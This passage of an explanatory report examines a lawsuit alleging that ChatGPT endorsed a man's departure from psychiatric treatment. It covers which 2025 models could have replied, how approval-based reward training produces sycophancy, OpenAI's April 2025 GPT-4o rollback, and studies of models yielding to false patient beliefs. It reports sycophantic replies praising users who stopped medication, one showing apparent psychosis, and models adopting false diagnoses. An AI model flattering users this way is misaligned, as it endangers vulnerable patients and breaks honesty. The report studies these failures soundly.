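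Both lawsuits are in San Francisco, accuse ChatGPT of practising medicine without a licence, and involve a patient moving away from treatment that a doctor had prescribed. Wan's parents, however, name the drug and the doses, and they allege that ChatGPT planned the reduction and told her to conceal it. Rosenthal reportedly alleges that ChatGPT reassured him about his own decision, and no source names the drug or says what he did with it. His logs would therefore need to contain more evidence than Wan's of what he had already decided and whether ChatGPT's replies changed what he did next.

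## Which ChatGPT models could have given the advice

Those logs could also help identify which model answered Rosenthal. No published account of his complaint found so far names the model, and CBS News' summary gives no dates for the conversations. The year alone doesn't identify the model, because OpenAI changed ChatGPT's default model, the one it uses when the user doesn't choose, three times in 2025.

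Similar complaints do name a model, usually GPT-4o. Tech Justice Law Project's *Winters Complaint* (2026) attributes several hundred messages of inaccurate medical advice to it. Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) alleges that it encouraged a man in a manic episode shortly before he lost consciousness from an overdose. Sam Nelson's parents also blame GPT-4o, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After Teen's Fatal Overdose*. Rosenthal may well have used it too, but these three cases are a poor sample of what ChatGPT's users were getting, because lawyers choose which cases to bring and Tech Justice Law is involved in all of them.

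### The models on offer in 2025

OpenAI's own dates are a better guide. The table below combines those in its *ChatGPT release notes* and *Model Release Notes*. Plus, Pro and Team were paid plans. Models whose names start with "o" and a number, such as o3, are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released new models gradually, so some people got each default later than the date shown.

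| Dates in 2025 | Default when signed in | Other models, and who could choose them | Changes within the period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January to 15 April | GPT-4o | Paid plans: o1 models. Everyone: o3-mini from 31 January. Pro: GPT-4.5 from 27 February, with other paid plans later | GPT-4o updates on 29 January and 27 March |
| 16 April to 13 May | GPT-4o | Paid plans: o3 and o4-mini | GPT-4o update on 25 April, reversed on 29 April |
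| 14 May to 6 August | GPT-4o | Plus, Pro and Team: GPT-4.1. Pro and Team: o3-pro from 10 June | An o4-mini update, withdrawn on 6 June |
| 7 to 11 August | GPT-5 | Paid plans: GPT-5 Thinking, and GPT-4o again after a brief withdrawal | GPT-4o at first hidden behind a setting |
| 12 August to 11 November | GPT-5 | Paid plans: GPT-4o in the main menu, with GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini through a setting. Pro only: GPT-4.5 | Warmer tone from 15 August, new training on users in distress from 3 October |
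| 12 November to 10 December | GPT-5.1 | Paid plans: GPT-5 and GPT-4o | Paying users got GPT-5.1 first |
| 11 to 31 December | GPT-5.2 | Paid plans: GPT-4o and other older models. Free users: a Thinking option | Automatic switching to reasoning ended for free users |

OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o only briefly in August. It began retiring the model when it launched GPT-5, according to McKay's *ChatGPT Just Got a Major Upgrade With GPT-5 and More Customization*. Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* reports that complaints from paying customers led the company to reverse course within 24 hours. On 12 August, OpenAI put GPT-4o back in the main menu for all paying users. VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users* quotes Sam Altman promising "plenty of notice" before any future removal.

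On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) gave 15 days' notice that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, and said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Free users could no longer choose it by then, so its share among paying users was presumably higher. Business, Enterprise and Edu customers could still use it until 3 April in custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that users set up for a particular purpose.

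GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for the first 218 days of 2025, until 7 August. If Rosenthal's conversations took place before then, GPT-4o is the most likely source of the advice, especially if he never changed the model. If they took place later, the source would probably be GPT-5 or one of its successors, unless he paid for ChatGPT and selected GPT-4o.

The advice may also have come from more than one model, since it allegedly continued after Rosenthal left hospital. The longest stretch without an announced change to the default model's conversational style was 100 days, from 29 April to 7 August. All the advice could have come from a single version if his conversations fell within that period, but probably not if they began in March or ran into the autumn.

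### Why a model's name is not enough

ChatGPT used at least four versions of GPT-4o between January and the end of April 2025. OpenAI's notes are vague about how these versions differed. The entry for 25 April, for an update that OpenAI soon withdrew, mentions better handling of memory and science problems, along with "subtle changes to the way it responds". Nothing in the entry would have led readers at the time to expect a different answer about stopping medication.

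Rosenthal's allegation of constant praise doesn't show that he was using ChatGPT in the four days before that version was withdrawn. Other versions could flatter users too, and those four days are a small part of the year in which he could have received the advice.

Some versions never had a public name. In June 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to o4-mini less than a week after releasing it, because its automated monitoring had detected an increase in flagged content. OpenAI can also change a model's behaviour without retraining it, by editing the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before the user's message. It edited GPT-4o's system prompt in May 2025 to improve image generation, and GPT-5.2 Instant's in January 2026 to make the model more conversational.

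The model name in ChatGPT's menu became even less informative with GPT-5, because software called a router now chose a model for each message, sending some to a fast model and others to a reasoning model. The router also sent sensitive parts of conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to reasoning models. On 3 October, OpenAI began sending these to an updated GPT-5 Instant instead, including when the user had selected a different non-reasoning model.

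If a subscriber chose GPT-4o that month, it could therefore have answered his ordinary medication questions while GPT-5 Instant answered a message about a crisis. Whether this would have helped Rosenthal depends partly on how he wrote. A calm message about deciding to stop a drug may show no sign of distress, so the router might have left it with the model he had chosen.

On the free plan, users could send only a limited number of messages to GPT-4o before ChatGPT moved them to a smaller model. This was GPT-4o mini until 14 May and GPT-4.1 mini after that. GPT-4o mini approved nearly half of the prohibited painkiller doses in the test by Kousar and colleagues. A long conversation about medication could have started with GPT-4o and switched to the weaker model before the question of dose came up.

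People who used ChatGPT without signing in did not get GPT-5 Instant until 22 October. Spoken conversations could also involve a different model, since one version of ChatGPT's voice feature still ran on GPT-4o mini in September.

Two people using the same model could get different answers if their settings differed. Custom instructions let a user write standing requests, such as "be direct" or "skip the disclaimers", which ChatGPT applies to its replies. From 7 August, users could also choose a personality. One of them, Listener, was "warm and laid-back" and reflected the user's thoughts back, which could be a poor match for someone deciding whether to stop treatment. Until 7 November, changes to these settings affected only new conversations. After that they also applied to existing ones, so Rosenthal's current settings may not match those in effect when he got a particular reply.

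ChatGPT's memory feature can give the model information that is not in the current conversation. From June 2025, ChatGPT drew on free users' recent chats as well as the details it had saved about them. If memory carried Rosenthal's reported bipolar symptoms into a later chat, the model had a warning it would not have had with a new user. If it carried only his complaints about his medication, the model might have been more likely to agree with him. Nobody has reported what ChatGPT's memory of him contained, or whether he had the feature switched on.

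### Which records would identify the model

Rosenthal's best record is probably an export of his ChatGPT account, which signed-in users can request in settings. These exports have generally included a file of conversations that gives the time and a short model label, such as "gpt-4o", for each reply. Identifying the version requires both, because GPT-4o changed between 24 and 26 April. The export may not include the system prompt, the memory that ChatGPT used for a given reply or any routing details.

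Reopening an old chat is much less useful because the model named in the menu today may not be the one that wrote the reply. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* explains that conversations held with retired models now default to newer ones. Asking ChatGPT now which model wrote the reply has the same problem. If Rosenthal asked at the time, the answer could help, since OpenAI said in October 2025 that ChatGPT would continue to tell users which model was active.

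Old screenshots could show which model Rosenthal had selected, though not always which model the router sent a message to. Receipts from OpenAI or an app store would show whether he was paying for ChatGPT in a given month. They are particularly useful for conversations after 7 August, when free users could not select GPT-4o.

OpenAI's server logs are probably the only way to establish exactly which version produced each message. They might also record the routing, the system prompt and any safety flags, but it isn't publicly clear how much of this OpenAI keeps or for how long.

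Other lawsuits suggest that OpenAI keeps a lot of data about its users. The complaint over Michael Lines alleges that OpenAI's systems stored every word he wrote and built a psychiatric profile of him. Another complaint, which Reason (2026) published, alleges that an automated system deactivated a user's account in August 2025 over suspected weapons activity, and that an employee reviewed the account the next day and restored it. If that is accurate, OpenAI's staff could read a particular user's stored conversations, but the records they saw may not have identified the model version.

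OpenAI may still have conversations that Rosenthal deleted. In May 2025, a federal judge in The New York Times' copyright case ordered the company to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The requirement to preserve new logs ended that September. Whether the preserved logs could be used in an unrelated lawsuit is a separate legal question.

Rosenthal's lawyers can ask for the server records in discovery, when each side must hand over relevant evidence. A complaint is filed before discovery, so even one that names GPT-4o usually relies on what the plaintiff could see, which may be enough to identify the model but rarely the update.

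### OpenAI's "earlier version" reply

OpenAI may answer Rosenthal as it answered Nelson's parents. In that case, it told CBS News that it had since updated the version of ChatGPT involved and no longer offered it. It also pointed to newer versions after Bowen Wan's parents sued, גואטה reported. Its reply to Scott Winters, a former pastor, was about how people should use ChatGPT. Kent's *Man sues OpenAI, alleging bad medical advice* quotes the company as saying that ChatGPT "is not a doctor".

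The claim that the old version is gone is very likely true, and would probably hold for Rosenthal too. By the end of March 2026, OpenAI had removed GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o4-mini, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT's ordinary menu. It later scheduled GPT-4.5 and o3 for retirement that summer.

"A version" is imprecise, however. If Nelson was using the default model in 2025, the Xanax suggestions he got in February and May came from different versions of GPT-4o. An update between the two evidently hadn't fixed the problem, which is a reason to want more reassurance from OpenAI than the fact that it has updated a model.

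People asking ChatGPT about medication today can't select GPT-4o, which OpenAI has retired. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had given GPT-5.2 additional guardrails to detect potential health concerns, but the safety of newer models' advice has to be tested separately. According to TNW's *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT's 'dangerous' medical advice*, a February 2026 study found that ChatGPT's dedicated health tool, which OpenAI had launched the month before, often gave poor advice, especially in emergencies.

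Ramaswamy, one of the study's researchers, told Fox News (2026) that the team used scenarios written by doctors instead of real conversations, and tested the tool at a single point in time although such systems change often. OpenAI moved ordinary chats to GPT-6 in October 2026, so the results may not apply to today's ChatGPT. But they show that retiring GPT-4o as the default had not by itself made the product's health advice reliable.

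Wan's case is weaker evidence on this point. She died in February 2026, about six months after GPT-5 became the default, so a newer model may have been involved. But reports don't name the model, and paying users could still select GPT-4o until February 13.

The reply is much less useful as an answer about what happened in 2025. It doesn't address whether the model was reasonably safe when Rosenthal used it, what OpenAI had tested before releasing it or what the company already knew about its faults. OpenAI said it retired GPT-4o because few people still chose it and newer models had gained the warmth and creative abilities its users liked. It didn't cite medical safety, so the retirement doesn't amount to an admission that GPT-4o was dangerous.

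The retirement also makes Rosenthal's allegations harder for outsiders to test. In the bromide case, the doctors could put a similar question to ChatGPT 3.5, but nobody outside OpenAI can now do the same with ChatGPT as it was in 2025. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT, it did not immediately change its API, the service that lets developers use its models directly. A closely related model was therefore still available, but without ChatGPT's system prompt or Rosenthal's memory and settings.

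OpenAI could run a better test if it kept the exact model version and the surrounding records. It could send Rosenthal's original messages again many times, because the same model can answer the same question differently, and count how often the replies gave a dose or encouraged him to depart from his treatment.

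## How ChatGPT was trained into agreeing with users

A test like that would show how often ChatGPT encouraged Rosenthal, but not why. The best-documented explanation is sycophancy. OpenAI has admitted that the way it trained GPT-4o made ChatGPT more sycophantic in April 2025.

### How people's preferences become a reward

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains its chat models. OpenAI starts with a base model, which has learned to continue text, and trains it on ideal replies from people and other models. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes replies to a prompt and reward signals score them. Training then makes the kinds of reply that score high more likely and those that score low less likely. The signals cover whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec (OpenAI's public document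 on how its models should behave), and whether users like it.

People can't score millions of replies by hand, so developers usually train a second model, a reward model, to imitate their judgement. Raters compare two replies to the same prompt and pick the better one, and the reward model learns to give the winner a higher score. In the standard method, the gap between two scores reflects how often people would choose one reply over the other:

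probability that people prefer A to B = 1/(1 + e^(−(score of A − score of B)))

Suppose raters choose an agreeing reply over a challenging one 60% of the time. The agreeing reply then scores higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. A chatbot that copied the raters would agree 60% of the time, but reinforcement learning favours the highest-scoring reply, so it can exaggerate a mild preference.

Developers usually limit this with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. In the textbook formula, training multiplies the odds of the agreeing reply by e^(gap/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. If β is 0.1, the odds rise about 58-fold, so a model that started out giving each reply half the time would end up agreeing about 98% of the time. These numbers are invented, and real training only approximates the formula, but a slight preference among raters can become a strong tendency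 in a model.

Raters may prefer agreement because it is pleasant, or because they can't tell which reply is right. For example, a man who writes that lithium dulls his mind and that he plans to stop it will probably enjoy praise for his self-knowledge more than a question about his last manic episode. He can rate the reply immediately, but a relapse might come weeks later, too late to affect the rating.

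*The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders* cites a 2023 study in which Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in five AI assistants across four kinds of task. In human preference data, they also found that a match with the user's views was one of the best predictors of which reply people chose.

In the same study, researchers also tested the reward model that Anthropic had used for its Claude 2 chatbot. The model rated a reply that agreed with a common misconception higher than one that briefly corrected it 95% of the time. It favored agreement less often when the correct reply also explained the mistake, but still did so 45% of the time for the hardest misconceptions.

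Sharma and colleagues found some sycophancy before reinforcement learning had begun, so preference training isn't the only cause. The base model's training text contains many people agreeing with each other, which may explain part of this early sycophancy. *Helpful, harmless, honest?* suggests that sycophancy may also arise because assuming the user is right is an easy way to appear helpful.

### The April 2025 update

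The April update to GPT-4o combined several changes, including to how the model used feedback, memory and recent data. One of them added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. In its second account, from 2 May, OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial by itself. But it believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

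Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, was surprised that OpenAI had apparently not trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings this way before. But in its first account, OpenAI described such ratings as an ordinary part of its training, so the change may have been in how it used them or how much weight it gave them.

An invented example shows how ratings can change the outcome. Suppose training scores each reply as

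total reward = main score + w × user approval

where the main score covers qualities such as accuracy and safety, and w is the weight on users' ratings. A user says he is going to stop a drug. A reply that challenges him gets a main score of 0.8 and an approval score of 0.3. A reply that agrees with him gets 0.6 and 0.9.

| Weight on approval (w) | Challenging reply | Agreeing reply |
|---|---|---|
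| 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 0.2 | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| 1/3 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 1.05 |

The agreeing reply scores higher overall when 0.6 + 0.9w is greater than 0.8 + 0.3w, which means when w is greater than 1/3. In every row, the model has the same medical knowledge and the challenging reply has the higher main score.

By the same arithmetic, two changes that are harmless separately can do damage together. If a developer adds approval with w at 0.25, the challenging reply still scores higher, by 0.875 to 0.825. It also scores higher, by 0.4 to 0.3, if the developer leaves approval out and halves the weight of the main score. But if the developer makes both changes, the agreeing reply scores higher, by 0.525 to 0.475. Something similar may have happened with GPT-4o, although OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and hasn't published the real weights.

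### Why OpenAI released it

OpenAI's automated tests of the updated model generally looked good, as did an A/B test in which a small number of users tried the new version. But OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs ratings, preferences between replies and usage. These are close to what the new reward signal had trained the model to improve, so a model that had learned to please people would be expected to pass.

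The safety tests that could block a release mostly dealt with malicious users, though OpenAI also tested answers to questions about suicide and health. It had no release test for sycophancy, even though its Model Spec discourages it and its staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time.

OpenAI's expert testers, who tried the model by hand, came closest to finding the problem. Some thought the model felt slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI's measurements looked good, and it released the update despite these concerns, mainly because the users who had tried it liked it. The company later admitted that this was a mistake, and Willison considers it OpenAI's biggest in the episode.

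OpenAI began releasing the GPT-4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company knew the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the problem quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours.

The original system prompt may have contributed to the flattery. Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, wrote in a post that the company had launched with a system message that had unintended effects on behaviour (quoted in VentureBeat, 2025). Willison believes that the Sunday fix removed an instruction to try to match the user's "vibe", but OpenAI hadn't confirmed this. If they are right, the flattery came partly from a written instruction and not only from the reward signals.

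Some plaintiffs go further and argue that OpenAI wanted a sycophantic product. Jacob Irwin, who spent 63 days in psychiatric facilities, alleges in a complaint published by Tech Justice Law (2025) that OpenAI and Sam Altman knowingly designed ChatGPT to be sycophantic. OpenAI's two accounts support the narrower claim that the company deliberately trained its model to win users' approval, knew that sycophancy was a risk and released the update despite its testers' doubts. Neither account suggests that OpenAI wanted ChatGPT to endorse bad decisions, but the company wrote both under heavy public criticism, and its internal records could show more.

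### The replies about stopping medication

Reports of the episode often mention that ChatGPT praised a user for stopping medication. ChatGPT gave at least two such replies, which are easy to confuse.

VentureBeat traces one of them to @AISafetyMemes, an X account that often criticises AI. The user wrote that they had stopped taking medication and had left their family because the family was sending radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT thanked the user, praised them for "taking control of your own life" and said it was proud of them. VentureBeat describes the message as an example prompt, so it was probably a test and not a real patient's account.

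The Verge reported that when one of its editors entered the same text, GPT-4o gave a more measured answer. The difference could be due to chance, the two users' settings or OpenAI's changes that week.

The second reply included "I honor your journey". According to CNN (2025), the user had told ChatGPT about stopping their "meds" and going through a spiritual awakening. In *Update that made ChatGPT 'dangerously' sycophantic pulled*, Gerken traces the exchange to a Reddit user and adds that OpenAI declined to comment on the case. The user may have been a real patient, but the published reports don't establish that, or show whether earlier messages influenced the answer.

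Both replies are plausible, since OpenAI acknowledged that the update validated doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. The first is more alarming because it answered a message with obvious signs of psychosis. The second message could have come from someone who was well, but the quoted reply didn't ask which drug they had stopped or how long ago. Neither reply shows how often GPT-4o responded this way, and experiments are more useful than screenshots for estimating that.

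### Experiments with medical requests

In *When helpfulness backfires*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested whether models would write something they had the knowledge to recognise as false. They used 50 drugs with both a brand name and a generic name, such as Tylenol and acetaminophen. The models could match these names almost perfectly. The researchers then made requests that treated the two names as different drugs, along the lines of asking why acetaminophen is safer than Tylenol.

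GPT-4o, GPT-4 and GPT-4o-mini complied with all 50 requests. Llama3-8B, a small model from Meta, complied with 47, and the larger Llama3-70B rejected 21. When the researchers told GPT-4o it could refuse, it rejected 31 of the 50. When they also prompted it to recall the relevant facts, it rejected 47 and correctly explained why. GPT-4o could therefore use those facts to reject the requests, but by default it complied.

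Further training also helped. Chen and colleagues trained GPT-4o-mini on 300 illogical drug requests paired with clear refusals, then tested it on cancer drugs not in the training set. It rejected all 100 illogical requests, up from 12 before the training. It also declined 5 of 20 reasonable requests, so the training may have made it somewhat too cautious.

These results are strong evidence that a model can contradict a medical fact it can correctly identify. They are weaker evidence about a patient's decision to stop treatment, because the requests didn't involve a patient making one. Chen and colleagues consider the behaviour sycophancy because the models went along with a belief they could identify as false, but the models may also have just been following the instruction to write something. Either behaviour could affect someone who asks for help stopping a drug.

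In SycEval, a 2025 study, Fanous and colleagues asked GPT-4o and two other models questions about mathematics and medicine, then disputed the answers. The models changed their answers in 58% of cases, but most of these changes corrected a wrong answer. The models changed a right answer to a wrong one in only about 15% of cases. A log of ChatGPT changing its answer after an objection therefore does not by itself prove sycophancy, because the objection may have been correct.

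Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues (2026), in *The Patient Is Always Right?*, dealt with this by keeping new medical information out of the patient's objection. They tested nine models, none of them GPT-4o, on 1,391 written cases. Each model first listed its five most likely diagnoses. Another model, playing the patient, then insisted over three turns that it had a particular condition. The researchers varied how far the claimed condition was from the correct diagnosis, and included made-up diseases.

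On average, the models adopted the patient's false belief as their leading diagnosis in 23.2% of conversations. The rate was 32.1% when the false belief was a plausible alternative to the correct diagnosis, and 43.0% when patients said they had a rare disease and that doctors had long dismissed them. Doctors have dismissed many people with a real illness, so a chatbot should take such accounts seriously, but being dismissed isn't evidence for a particular diagnosis.

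The study opens with a case similar to Rosenthal's. In 2025, Joe Riley, an elderly man with leukaemia, refused his oncologist's recommended treatment after an unnamed AI convinced him that he had a rare complication. His son asked two doctors whose research the AI had cited, and both contradicted the AI. Riley eventually agreed to treatment, but too late, and he died of the cancer. The AI seems to have misdescribed the research and then reinforced the belief this created.

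### What remained after the rollback

The rollback didn't return users to a version free of sycophancy. While OpenAI was still fixing the problem, Altman wrote that "the last couple of" GPT-4o updates had made the model too sycophantic, according to VentureBeat. The update before the one OpenAI withdrew came out on 27 March, and OpenAI apparently restored that version.

OpenAI promised to make behaviour problems such as sycophancy a reason to block a release, and to add tests for them. It also planned an optional trial phase for some updates and said it would give more weight to testers' impressions. However, Fortune (2025) reported that experts saw no easy fix and thought the whole industry had the problem. Emmett Shear, who was briefly OpenAI's chief executive in 2023, called sycophancy the inevitable result of shaping a model's personality with A/B tests.

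GPT-5's system card, the report on tests and risks that OpenAI published with the model in August 2025, gives the clearest figures for the change in sycophancy from GPT-4o. OpenAI had scored replies for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward signal to train against the behaviour, the same method that had helped produce it. On a fixed set of prompts that could draw out sycophantic replies, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's fast model 0.052 and its reasoning model 0.040, where lower is better. In early tests with real users, the fast model gave sycophantic replies 69% less often than GPT-4o to free users and 75% less often to paying users.

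This is good evidence of a large improvement, but OpenAI designed and scored the test, and a model trained on one measure of sycophancy will tend to do well on similar ones. The figures also cover conversations in general, and a person discussing psychiatric medication may be more vulnerable than the average user. Even so, they show that GPT-4o was still much more sycophantic than its successor months after the rollback, while it was ChatGPT's default model.

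After some users complained that GPT-5 was cold, OpenAI made it warmer on 15 August and said that its internal tests had found no rise in sycophancy. It may be hard to keep a model warm without making it more sycophantic. Manoranjan and colleagues cite work by Ibrahim and colleagues, who trained models to be warmer and found that the models validated incorrect beliefs more often. The effect was especially strong when users expressed sadness, as they often do in conversations about mental health.

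Newer models still have the problem, but to different degrees. In the diagnosis experiment, GPT-5.6 Luna, the free ChatGPT model at the time, adopted a plausible false diagnosis in 15.7% of conversations and an invented disease in 2.8%. The rates for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 were 10.7% and 0%. Luna's diagnoses were less stable than its low rates suggest, because it changed its leading diagnosis in 41.5% of the conversations about a plausible false belief, usually to something the patient hadn't proposed.

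*FIGS* (2026) is a broader test of sycophancy over several turns, with 390 scenarios in which a model should resist the user and 110 in which some validation is appropriate. GPT-6-Astra failed 27.4% of the scenarios that called for resistance, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash failed 64.4%. Instructing the models to put accuracy first cut these rates to 3.1% and 7.4%. Nearly all the failures came after the first reply, so a test with a single question would miss most of them.

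The differences between companies are evidence against Shear's view that the outcome is inevitable. But the instruction also raised failure rates in the scenarios where validation was appropriate, from 0.9% to 15.5% for GPT-6-Astra and from 5.5% to 41.8% for Gemini. About half of the new failures across the models were severe. A patient whose side effects are real could get a colder answer from a model with such an instruction, and might stop consulting it or stop mentioning the drug.

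None of these studies measured how often ChatGPT endorses a decision to stop psychiatric medication. Their rates also come from scenarios that researchers designed to provoke failures, so they can't be used to estimate how likely Rosenthal was to get a sycophantic reply.

### How well sycophancy explains Rosenthal's allegations

Sycophancy best explains ChatGPT's alleged endorsement of Rosenthal's departure from his treatment. A model trained too heavily on user approval would probably reassure and praise a man who had already made up his mind, as Al Bayan's account suggests Rosenthal had. If the conversations took place after GPT-5 became the default, sycophancy is a less likely but still possible explanation.

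Sycophancy may explain how ChatGPT allegedly helped Rosenthal choose drugs, depending on who first named them. If he asked about a drug he already wanted and ChatGPT found reasons to take it, sycophancy is a good explanation. If he only described his symptoms and ChatGPT proposed a drug he hadn't mentioned, he had given it no plan to agree with. It may instead have followed a general treatment guideline without enough information about him, under rules that allowed it to recommend drugs.

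Sam Nelson's parents allege in their complaint, quoted by Bloomberg Law, that ChatGPT based its drug suggestions on the experience Nelson wanted, and also that it began "pushing" increasingly dangerous amounts and combinations. The first allegation fits sycophancy well. If the second is accurate, ChatGPT went beyond Nelson's wishes, although it may have based those suggestions on signs in his earlier messages that he would welcome them.

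A wrong dose may be an ordinary mistake. The paracetamol error in the test by Kousar and colleagues, for example, looks like an oversight, not an attempt to please anyone. A correct dose for an unsuitable patient may instead mean that OpenAI allowed ChatGPT to answer dose questions without first asking about the patient. Sycophancy is more likely if ChatGPT first declined to give a dose, or gave a lower one, and changed its answer when Rosenthal pressed it.

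*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) defines sycophancy to include presenting uncertain claims as facts, so confidently recommending a wrong dose could qualify even if Rosenthal had expressed no preference. That definition is reasonable for studying training, since raters may reward confidence as well as agreement. It is less useful for explaining a particular reply, because it treats many ordinary errors as sycophancy.

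Complete chat logs could help separate these explanations:

| What the logs might contain | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Rosenthal announces a plan, and ChatGPT praises it without asking about the drug or his history | Sycophancy |
| ChatGPT warns him, he objects without adding any facts, and it then supports his plan | Sycophancy |
| He asks a neutral question, and ChatGPT recommends a drug that conflicts with facts he has given | Factual error or a failure to use the information |
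| ChatGPT gives doses outside the recommended range, some higher and some lower than he wanted | Factual error |
| ChatGPT gives correct doses with the usual warnings, whatever he seems to want | Permissive rules |

These explanations can overlap. ChatGPT could have agreed with a plan and also given a wrong dose for it. Or permissive rules could have allowed it to discuss a drug that it then recommended because of sycophancy. Rosenthal's settings could also matter. If he had used custom instructions to ask ChatGPT to be encouraging, its praise would partly be a response to that request.

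The direction of any change in ChatGPT's answers is especially important. Manoranjan and colleagues found that a patient who expressed doubt without suggesting a diagnosis changed the models' leading diagnosis more often than most patients who suggested one. A model may therefore abandon a correct answer because its answers are unstable under pressure, rather than to match the user's view. If ChatGPT's answers moved repeatedly towards what Rosenthal wanted, that would be better evidence of sycophancy than a single changed answer.

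If OpenAI can rerun Rosenthal's messages, it could test whether sycophancy caused the alleged advice by changing his stated preference and keeping his diagnosis, symptoms and side effects the same. In one set of messages he would want to depart from his treatment, as he allegedly did, and in the other he would want to continue it. If ChatGPT usually endorsed whichever choice he favoured, sycophancy would be the likely cause. If it encouraged him to depart from treatment in both sets, the cause would be its medical judgement or the rules it was following.

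## OpenAI's rules, tests and safeguards for health answers in 2025

OpenAI sets out its rules for ChatGPT in its Model Spec, which it revised several times in 2025. Its usage policies cover what customers may do with its products. Reports about ChatGPT and medicine often confuse the two. If ChatGPT picks a drug for someone against the Model Spec, that is a fault in the model's behaviour and not a breach of the usage policies, which only a customer can break.

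### The Model Spec on medication

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) says that ChatGPT should answer medical, legal and financial questions with information but not "definitive advice that would be best given by a licensed professional". It should also add a short note that it isn't a professional, a recommendation to see one, or both. Under a separate rule on mental health, ChatGPT should be supportive but avoid giving diagnoses or recommending "specific treatments or medication".

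Both rules were in force for most of 2025. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the February version, already lists them, and OpenAI kept their wording in October.

OpenAI illustrates the medical rule with a user who gets dizzy on standing up. In the good answer, ChatGPT explains that a drop in blood pressure typically causes this, mentions what can bring it on and describes when to see a doctor. The bad answer presents the same condition as a diagnosis, simply telling the user, "You have orthostatic hypotension."

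Simply refusing to advise a user can also break OpenAI's rules. In one of OpenAI's examples of a violation, ChatGPT tells a suicidal user that it is not a therapist before giving a helpline number. Rosenthal reportedly argues in his complaint that ChatGPT should have declined to advise him and sent him to a professional. Under OpenAI's own standard, ChatGPT should also give useful information.

The medical rule has "developer" authority, so a company building on OpenAI's models can relax it but a ChatGPT user can't. The mental health rule has only "user" authority, so in principle someone could loosen it by asking ChatGPT to recommend specific psychiatric drugs, though the ban on definitive medical advice would still apply. Rosenthal's custom instructions, if he had any, could also matter.

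If a user describes weeks of low mood and asks which antidepressant to take, OpenAI's published rules say ChatGPT can explain which drugs doctors usually try first and what they check beforehand, but shouldn't choose one for the user. If ChatGPT chose Rosenthal's drugs, as he seems to allege, it went against those rules. Its training may have followed them imperfectly.

The rules are less clear about doses, which neither rule mentions. The range on a drug's label is information, "take 50 mg tonight" is definitive advice, and many answers fall in between. Another rule, which neither developers nor users can change, bars advice that could cause immediate physical harm if it is wrong. ChatGPT's suggestion that Sam Nelson take Xanax after 15 grams of kratom appears to break that rule, even though the Xanax dose was ordinary.

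A user who asks "may I stop?" is also asking for definitive advice, so a plain yes would break the medical rule. Praise for someone who has already decided to stop is harder to judge. The mental health rule discourages "unrealistic reassurances" and "normalizing harmful behavior", but it also encourages ChatGPT to reinforce positive behaviour, such as by praising a user's resilience. To apply the rule correctly, ChatGPT has to determine whether stopping this drug is positive or harmful for this person. A model trained towards agreement will probably treat the user's decision as positive.

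The version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* dated 27 October 2025 added a rule against encouraging delusions or mania. In one example, a user who feels incredible after two nights without sleep wants the cheapest flight to Iceland the next day. Instead of searching for flights, ChatGPT should mention the lack of sleep and suggest talking to a professional or someone the user trusts. The same approach would suit a user who suddenly feels too well to need lithium. OpenAI described the addition as making a longstanding goal explicit, but for most of 2025 the *Model Spec* had no specific rule about mania.

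### The October 2025 policy change

Two days later, a new version of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) took effect. It prohibits using the company's services for "provision of tailored advice that requires a license", including medical advice, without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. Some people concluded that ChatGPT would stop answering medical questions.

The claim that ChatGPT had stopped giving medical and legal advice was wrong. Karan Singhal, OpenAI's head of medical AI according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's behavior on medical and legal topics stays the same*, denied it publicly. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT will still offer medical and legal advice* quotes his statement that "model behavior remains unchanged." OpenAI had also just reissued the Model Spec with both health rules intact, which supports his statement. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability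 Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* (2025) found that the update to the terms was mostly a change in wording, and that ChatGPT still drafted contracts on request.

The restriction existed before October. *API usage policy*, a forum post by someone building a medical app, quotes an older clause against providing tailored medical advice "without review by a qualified professional". In October, OpenAI widened the clause's scope by replacing separate rules for different products with a single set, so it now covered ordinary ChatGPT users as well as developers.

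It is less clear what the clause prohibited an ordinary user from doing. In the complaint it filed for Scott Winters, Tech Justice Law interprets the clause as a ban on using ChatGPT to get personal medical advice. That reading is possible, but "provision" more naturally means giving advice to someone else. The current version of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in effect since 20 November, is clearer because it is aimed at people "building or offering AI tools" that give others such advice. Neither the changelog nor OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026), a summary of the changes, mentions the new wording.

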